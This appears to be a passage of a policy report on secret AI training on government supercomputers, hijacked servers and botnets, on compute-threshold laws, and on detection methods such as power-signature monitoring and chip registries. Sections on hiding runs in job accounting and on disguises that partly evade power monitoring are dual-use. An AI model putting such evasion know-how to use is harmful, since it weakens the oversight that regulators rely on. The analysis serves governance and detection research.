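Public supercomputers have been used to train large language models since at least 2022. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on the Jean Zay supercomputer with a grant of computing time from the French government. Training ran for nearly four months, from March to July 2022, on 384 Nvidia A100 accelerators. It covered 366 billion tokens and used about 3.9×10^23 FLOP. Including interruptions, the accelerators averaged about 32% of their peak performance, which supports the efficiency assumed here, though for a much smaller group of chips.

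Apertus, released in September 2025 by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, was a far larger effort. The bigger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers used up to 4,096 accelerators, fewer than half of those in Alps. They put the total at about six million accelerator-hours. That is two months with all 4,096 running continuously, but the developers estimated that it would realistically take about three with interruptions.

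Training Apertus took 6.7×10^24 FLOP, about 14 times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet, and twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. A small country has therefore already trained a model in the middle of the three levels of compute, and did so openly on a computer shared with other scientists.

Spain reached the same level with ALIA-40b, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on more than 9 trillion tokens. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained it on up to 2,048 H100s in its MareNostrum 5 machine. The training used about 2.3×10^24 FLOP, which would take 2,048 H100s at least six weeks at 30% of their peak speed.

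Japan has trained a language model on a supercomputer that has no accelerators. Fugaku-LLM, released in 2024, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 380 billion tokens on 13,824 of Fugaku's nearly 159,000 nodes. Training took only about 3×10^22 FLOP, a third of the lowest level. The run shows that a machine like LineShine could train a language model, but it is weak evidence that such a machine could train a model that needs several thousand times more compute.

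Many scientific models are much smaller. gentic.news mentions an open-source model, trained on 1.5 million physics papers, that American officials presented as part of the Genesis Mission. If each paper averages 10,000 tokens, that is 15 billion tokens, a thousandth of Apertus's training data.

### Why a government would get less than the peak

Scientific supercomputers often have the wrong balance of hardware for AI. A climate or nuclear weapons simulation needs 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI training works with much less precise numbers, so AI companies prefer chips that devote more of their circuitry to low-precision arithmetic. Lux, which was designed for both kinds of work, has about a ninth of El Capitan's peak 64-bit performance but nearly a quarter of its peak AI performance.

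The age of government supercomputers makes this worse, because a laboratory usually keeps one for five years or more, while AI companies add new chips every year. Frontier was the fastest supercomputer in the world in 2022, but each of its accelerators has less than half the 16-bit speed of an H100 and about a seventh of the speed of an MI355X. Lux, which uses MI355X chips, has two-thirds of Frontier's AI computing power with about a tenth as many accelerators.

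The biggest loss comes from sharing the computers with other projects. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility offers time on Aurora and its other systems to researchers anywhere in the world, who compete for it through peer review and publish their findings (ALCF 2024). El Capitan mainly helps the United States maintain its nuclear weapons without test explosions. An AI project that received a tenth of El Capitan's capacity would need about six months to match the compute used to train GPT-4 and nearly two and a half years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

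Ordinary government computers would add very little. A ministry's servers handle email, tax records and databases, and most have no accelerators. If a server has 64 processor cores running at 2.5 billion cycles per second, and each core completes 64 operations per cycle, its peak is about 10^13 FLOP per second, a hundredth of an H100's. A government that put 10,000 such servers to work on one model would have the computing power of 100 H100s. Even at a third of peak and with no time lost to communication, the servers would take more than three years to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Government desktop PCs are worse, since few have good graphics cards.

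Software is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips, while Frontier and El Capitan use AMD's and Aurora uses Intel's. But in 2024 the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI trained one copy of its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on AMD accelerators in the Finnish supercomputer LUMI and another on Nvidia accelerators, and the two performed almost identically. Engineers still have to adapt the software to each machine and find the faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together.

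Shortages of skilled people and data may last longer than a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek-V3 is a much stronger model than Apertus despite using half the compute. Some of the difference comes from choices that an illicit project wouldn't have to make. Apertus's Swiss developers left out text from websites that had asked AI companies not to use it, and they gave unusual weight to languages other than English. DeepSeek's design also used compute more efficiently, and its team had long experience of training large models. Governments can hire such people, but they compete with companies that pay far more.

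### What a determined state could change

Most of these limits depend on a government's priorities, which can change quickly. In March 2020, the White House, IBM and the Department of Energy set up a consortium that gave researchers studying COVID-19 rapid access to some of the most powerful American supercomputers. A leader who considered an AI model equally urgent could do the same, but the machine's other work would have to stop. Pausing university research for three months would be a minor political problem, but taking El Capitan away from the nuclear weapons programme would meet resistance from within the government.

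A state can also buy new machines, but this can be slow. The Lux project had strong political support and a plan to share costs with AMD, as part of an arrangement worth more than $1 billion that also covers Discovery. Even so, Lux missed its target of early 2026 and first appeared in the ranking in November 2026, almost 13 months after it was announced in October 2025. Governments also have to compete with other buyers for hardware. Only 27 new systems joined the November list, the fewest ever, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres absorbing new hardware. A government in a hurry could outbid the data centres, or order chipmakers to serve it first if it has authority over them.

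Renting computers from a company is usually quicker. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, rented up to 4,096 A100 chips from Amazon to train Falcon 180B. The training used about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 needed a year later. The American partnership with Nvidia and Oracle likewise promised Department of Energy researchers immediate access to AI computing while the companies built the new machines. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for American agencies, including data centres for classified work. It planned about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, more than 40 times the power El Capitan draws.

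Renting brings more people into the project, which matters if the run is secret or illegal. The company would know the size of the job, even if it couldn't see what the agency was training. Staff with security clearances can keep the secret, as defence contractors routinely do, but they can also report the run or refuse to take part.

The most drastic option is to commandeer a company's computers, which some governments could do more easily than others. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 empowered the president to make companies put defence orders ahead of other orders. Outright seizure is harder to justify, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

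*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a scenario in which the American government races to build advanced AI itself. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes such a race, and treats how a national project would bring in other developers as an open question. Hardware would be easier to obtain than expertise. A government that took over Fairwater Atlanta would gain eight times the computing power of El Capitan in a day, but it would also need the company's training methods and the engineers who know how to run the site. If the engineers cooperated, the government might not need to train a model from scratch, because it could fine-tune one the company had already finished.

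The computers that the richest states own today don't firmly limit what those states could train. Existing computers matter more for smaller states that have one good supercomputer and no large AI company, and for an agency that wants to act without telling the rest of its government. The Alps supercomputer could match the compute used to train GPT-4 in about 11 weeks if it did nothing else, and Isambard-AI could do so in about five months.

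### Employees and intruders who diverted public machines

Individuals have also tried to use public supercomputers for their own purposes, usually to mine cryptocurrency. In February 2014, Harvard discovered that someone had set up an operation to mine Dogecoin on its Odyssey research cluster. According to an internal email, the operation had consumed significant resources. The university permanently barred the person from its research computers. It didn't explain publicly how it had found the operation, but heavy use of a shared cluster is easy to notice when other people are waiting to use it.

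The same year, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The computing time was worth about $150,000, and the bitcoin between $8,000 and $10,000. At the cheapest H100 rental price given earlier, $150,000 would now pay for a training run of about 10^23 FLOP, though it bought far less computation in 2014.

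In a more serious case, the Russian nuclear weapons centre in Sarov confirmed in February 2018 that the authorities had detained several engineers for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its computers. According to Russian press reports, security staff caught the engineers when they tried to connect a supercomputer to the internet. The centre kept that machine offline to protect its secrets, so the attempt alone was enough to raise an alarm. A court later sent one of the engineers to prison for more than three years.

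An insider training a model would not have to make that mistake. Mining needs regular contact with a cryptocurrency network, but training can run entirely inside the machine once the data is there. The insider would still have to bring in several terabytes of text and take out the finished model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. At a weapons laboratory, moving either the text or the model without permission would be risky.

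Outsiders have also broken into supercomputers. In May 2020 centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland shut out their users after finding intruders. Administrators at the University of Edinburgh closed access to ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, on 11 May after discovering that someone had compromised its login machines. Several German centres made similar announcements within days. The intruders had used stolen login details to move from one institution to another, according to the security team of EGI, a federation that links European research computers. The team found that they had mined the cryptocurrency Monero in at least one set of attacks, but the purpose of the others was less clear.

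Once a few centres had raised the alarm, others checked their own systems, and ARCHER's users had to replace their passwords and login keys before they could log in again. A training run spread over several of these machines could have lost access to all of them in the same week.

These cases suggest that administrators notice mining on public supercomputers, but the sample is biased because it excludes any operations they missed. Training might also be harder to recognise than mining. Administrators can treat any mining program on a research machine as suspicious, but many scientists now have permission to train neural networks there, so an administrator who saw accelerators running AI software such as PyTorch would have no reason to suspect misuse.

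The accounting system is a better safeguard. Users of a supercomputer normally submit jobs to a queue, and the system records who ran each job, on how many nodes and for how long. Centres often limit a single job to a day or two, so a run lasting weeks would leave a long series of entries under one project, which would look strange for a user with a small allocation.

An illicit training run might look normal on a government supercomputer if the user had a large allocation of computing time. A run of 10^23 FLOP would take about 60,000 node-hours on Frontier, where the biggest science projects receive several hundred thousand a year. A researcher with such an allocation could train a small, unapproved model and describe it as part of the project. The researcher would risk being caught later, when the funders asked for the scientific results.

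Larger runs are much harder to hide this way. Training DeepSeek-V3 would occupy all of the El Capitan supercomputer for three days, or a thousand of its accelerators for four months. Someone would have to approve that much time, and researchers who were denied it would ask why.

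## Would laws and monitoring catch such a training run?

Breaking into other people's computers to build a botnet is a crime in most countries, but a government that trains a model on its own computers usually breaks no law. Most methods for finding secret AI training rely on detecting large groups of accelerators, which a botnet doesn't have and a government may lawfully own.

### Hijacking is already a crime

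Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both punish unauthorised access, whatever the computers are used for. The American law also covers fraud in which the intruder takes only the use of a computer, if that use is worth more than $5,000 in a year. Ninety days' use of five hijacked accelerator servers, enough for a training run of 10^23 FLOP, would be worth about $230,000.

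Prosecutors don't need an AI law to charge someone who trains a model on a botnet. An American executive order of June 2026 tells agencies to prioritise enforcement against AI-enabled cybercrime, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). That phrase more naturally means crimes committed with AI than stealing computing power to build it, but the same investigators would probably be interested in both.

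An employee who uses a valid login to divert a publicly owned computer may not have broken into anything, so a case against them may depend on fraud law or the terms of the account. Penalties in past cryptocurrency mining cases ranged from a ban at Harvard to prison in Russia.

### Laws that depend on training compute

A few AI laws apply only when a developer uses more than a set amount of compute.

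| Rule | Training compute | Who has duties | Government projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | companies and others that supply general-purpose models in the EU | exempt if exclusively for military, defence or national security use |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | anyone who trains such a model, but mostly large companies | partly exempt |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data | developers and cloud providers | reports went to the federal government itself |

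Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a possible "systemic risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that its provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. But the Act does not cover research and development before a model is released on the market, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. A developer who trained a model and kept it secret might therefore have no duties under the Act.

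The military exemption is broad. Under *Recital 24* in the Act's preamble (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), it applies to private companies as well as public bodies, so a defence contractor can benefit. It doesn't cover a ministry that trains a chatbot for the public. Cases in between are less clear, such as an intelligence agency sharing a model with the police. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and a future court ruling could narrow the exemption.

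SB 53 defines a frontier developer as any "person" who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, which could include a criminal gang. But under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must publish a short report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only the larger developers can be fined for violations, up to $1 million each.

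The Californian law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. El Capitan, for example, is in California, at a laboratory that a private contractor runs for the Department of Energy. If that laboratory trained a model above the threshold, the contractor could probably cite its federal contract, or the general rule that states can't regulate federal agencies, to argue that the law didn't apply.

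Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the closest the United States came to a national reporting rule. It covered developers, and also cloud providers whose clusters could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, the peak rate of about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, 2026). The order set a lower threshold for biological models, which is the only one in the table that a run on five stolen servers could have reached. The same run would use a hundredth of the compute at which the stricter EU duties begin, and a thousandth of California's threshold.

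At the speed estimated earlier, the government supercomputer El Capitan would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in nine days and the 10^26 threshold in about three months. But these laws wouldn't reveal a run that its developer wanted to hide. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent way to check them.

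### The voluntary American arrangements of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order letting companies submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release. The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to a line quoted by NOTUS. The National Security Agency plays a central role in the reviews, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The details were still secret in September, when advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish them.

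Later that month, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

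Both arrangements are for companies, and neither appears to cover the government's own training runs. Days after the June order, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to an analysis published by Fudan University, the memorandum leaves responsibility for military and intelligence AI within those agencies' own chains of command, which means the government supervises its own projects. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, nonetheless sees the two directives as a turn towards caution.

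Ansari described international proposals to limit training as conceptual or in early negotiation as of April 2026. A state that secretly trains a model on its own computers today would probably not be breaking any international rule about AI, so this kind of "illicit" run is largely hypothetical until a treaty limits training.

### How investigators could look for undeclared training

Governments and researchers have proposed many ways to find secret AI data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for policing an international agreement. Six included satellite surveillance, five included power monitoring, and five included protection for whistleblowers.

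Satellites can photograph a large data centre's buildings and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. For AI, images are most useful for choosing which sites to inspect, because they can show that a building gives off a lot of heat but not what its computers are doing.

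A chip registry would record who owns each accelerator and where it is. Customs data could help to fill it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that tracking chips from the factory onwards could work even if a developer used several relatively small clusters. But a registry would list a hijacked server under its lawful owner's name.

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, because they need this for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these companies should have legal obligations connected with AI development. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from computer activity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to hide their activity. Each company also sees only its own machines. Checking customers' identities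 wouldn't expose a thief using a stolen account, because the account is in the victim's name, though the victim would eventually see the bill.

Chips could also count their own operations, which would measure training compute directly, but working versions don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that the feature would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

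Whistleblowers can reveal what a computer is for, which is the hardest thing to learn from outside. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report certain dangers or violations of the law. Inspectors can then visit a suspicious site. Baker and colleagues suggest that they also check the building's design, as nuclear inspectors do, so that nobody can add hidden rooms.

### Two studies of electricity use

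Two studies from late 2026 estimate how well investigators could use electricity meters outside the computers to find training. One covers training inside a known data centre, and the other covers undeclared accelerators anywhere on a country's grid.

During training, accelerators draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results. In a data centre this cycle repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on the main supply could detect this pattern. Earlier research by Gargiulo and Kulp, cited in their paper, had distinguished training from other computing with 97% accuracy, but used a probe clamped around an accelerator's own power cables. An outside inspector could install and protect a meter on the main supply without trusting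 the operator.

The rhythm drifts because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and chips slow down when they overheat. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. They tested it on simulated five-minute recordings, 200 with a large training run and 200 in which the main job was inference. Both sets also had eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the background.

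When set to raise false alarms on 1% of the recordings without a large run, the method caught 96% to 100% of the training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm didn't drift, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The new method worked with a meter that took just two readings a second.

With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, since a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues solved this by combining the evidence from many periods, which cut the false-alarm rate for a whole day to about 0.1%.

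They also tested eight ways an operator could disguise the rhythm. Only one kind worked well against the new method, and its strongest version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used it. In small experiments, an operator using this kind of disguise also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

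These results are promising, but they come from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre and had to design their own model of the power used for inference. Their method also identifies training only by its rhythm, and other programs can produce a similar one. It might be especially difficult to use on a scientific supercomputer, because large simulations can also alternate between calculating and exchanging data.

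The method would be of little use against a botnet of gaming PCs. Much of the rhythm in power use comes from chips waiting for each other, and a PC with one graphics card has no other chips to wait for. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on a single A100, the chip's power use varied by only a few watts out of about 370.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether American electricity companies could find undeclared accelerators. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that could go unregistered under a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). With cooling, the site would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 average American homes.

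The power use from training a model would be obvious in a house and unusual in most businesses. Parshall compares each building's average power use with its peak. Most businesses close at night, so their average is typically about half their peak, while a site training a model stays near its peak all the time. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month.

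Accelerators that share a meter with a large business are harder to spot. To find those, Parshall considers inspections of randomly chosen sites and calculates how many it would take to have a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a training run within two years. If k of N possible sites are taking part, the chance that n visits miss all of them is roughly

(1 − k/N)^n.

A bigger run needs more sites, so k is larger and inspectors need fewer visits. The table shows Parshall's estimates and others that are less favourable to the inspectors.

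| Training compute | Inspections a year | Less favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 270 | 800 |

The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these numbers are realistic for a government that takes the problem seriously. The numbers hold only if an inspector who visits the right site always finds the accelerators. If inspectors missed them half the time, the numbers would roughly double.

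Electricity companies have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the provincial utility, BC Hydro. The company compared the power sent down each line with the power that customers' meters recorded, which allowed it to locate many of the growers and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. Sacramento's utility used a much lower threshold, giving police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. That led to a lawsuit, and Parshall acknowledges that collecting data from customers' meters raises privacy concerns.

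Even Sacramento's limit is too high to catch a botnet. An RTX 3060 graphics card draws about 170 watts, less than a twentieth of that limit and about a 150th of the power of Parshall's smallest site. A botnet of 100,000 such cards running at once would use 17 megawatts. If the cards were all in one building, they would be easy to find, since Parshall puts the threshold at which satellites can readily detect a site at about 10 megawatts. If they were spread over 100,000 homes, each home's electricity bill would rise only slightly.

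Grid monitoring has a different weakness against governments. A foreign inspector couldn't trust the meter readings if the state under suspicion owned the electricity company or could order it to change its records. Parshall assumes that the people looking for secret computers can trust those readings.

### Botnets and government computers compared

| Method | Botnet of home PCs | Hijacked accelerator servers | Secret government run |
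|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | nothing to see | an ordinary data centre | a large site, but not its purpose |
| Electricity use | too small a change in each home | little change if the servers were already busy | useful if outsiders can trust the readings |
| Chip registry | no registered chips | chips listed under the owner's name | useful if the state registers its chips |
| Cloud records | little to find | unexplained jobs and charges | useful only if the state rents computers |
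| Whistleblowers | few insiders | few insiders | many staff who know something |
| Inspections | possible on any infected PC | possible with the owner's help | only if the state agrees |

A botnet would escape nearly all the methods designed to catch illicit AI training, but ordinary security work could expose it. Internet providers, security companies and thousands of device owners would hold traces of its activity, and they could report what they found without the operator's permission. Police have disrupted many botnets with their help. Investigators would be looking for malicious software, though, so they might take down a botnet without realising it had trained a model.

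Hijacked accelerators are easier to notice, and their owner is likely to find the intrusion before any AI regulator does. But some of the mining attacks described earlier went on for months.

A state has much more control over the evidence. It can classify the building, the staff and the purchase records, and it employs the officials who inspect its data centres. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may already have large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centres and be unwilling to let anyone track them. Even an honest government may keep foreign inspectors out of a military site to protect other secrets, and its rivals then can't tell whether the site also contains a secret AI cluster.

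Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as a precedent for overcoming such distrust. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites. Both governments had to want an agreement, though, and Barnett thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept similar checks on AI unless they believe the checks are necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

Without inspections, the best chance of discovering a state project is probably through its staff or a rival's intelligence service. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. A less ambitious project would be harder to detect this way, because an agency that wanted a GPT-4-level model could follow published methods and use staff it already had.

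### Can governments keep control through hardware?

Governments can still monitor the hardware behind the largest training runs because it is concentrated in relatively few big data centres. The dispute is about how long this will remain true and whether monitoring will be enough.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of training outside a single data centre. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several sites, while in decentralised training many contributors supply the computers and nobody is in charge. The paper treats decentralised training as the greater concern because there is nobody a government could order to stop. It is also harder to detect. As of 2025, however, no training network had become fully decentralised. A botnet wouldn't be fully decentralised either, since it has an operator.

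Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful and the companies with the most computing power to stay ahead, because low-communication training lets developers use chips in more places but doesn't reduce the number they need. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models a well-funded developer training on purchased accelerators rather than on a botnet. Rahman concludes that distributed training could defeat current rules, but that chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make it detectable again.

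Barnett is more pessimistic about what happens if governments wait. More chips are reaching more countries, some through smuggling, and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of that reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The compute needed to train a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would fall to 10^23 in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or just over one year at the fastest. The five stolen servers could then train such a model in about 90 days.

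This is the strongest argument for expecting the problem to grow, but the range is so wide that the timing is very uncertain. A model that counts as advanced today may be unremarkable by then. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, so the paper's standard for monitoring is demanding. A government that only wanted to know about the largest runs could tolerate many more untracked chips.

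Barnett's proposals are mostly meant to keep hardware easy to find. They include chips that report their location and limits on direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power through the cloud instead. These measures would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster but would do little about home computers that people already own.

Milton Mueller, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024), he argues that "AI" is just a label for many uses of ordinary computing, which depend on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, so controlling AI itself would mean controlling all four. In a related paper whose abstract appears on The Living Library, he calls this "total control of distributed computing" and recommends regulating particular applications instead. He also warns about harm to free expression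 and competition.

Mueller's argument is convincing for botnets. Gaming PCs are ordinary computers, so a government would have to monitor what people do at home to find out whether any were training a model. The existing law against hacking deals with the problem while intruding much less on privacy. The argument is less convincing for the largest models, because a data centre with tens of thousands of accelerators is easy to distinguish from ordinary computers, and governments can monitor it without monitoring everyone. Regulating applications would also be little help against a secret state project, since the state could keep the uses of its model secret too.
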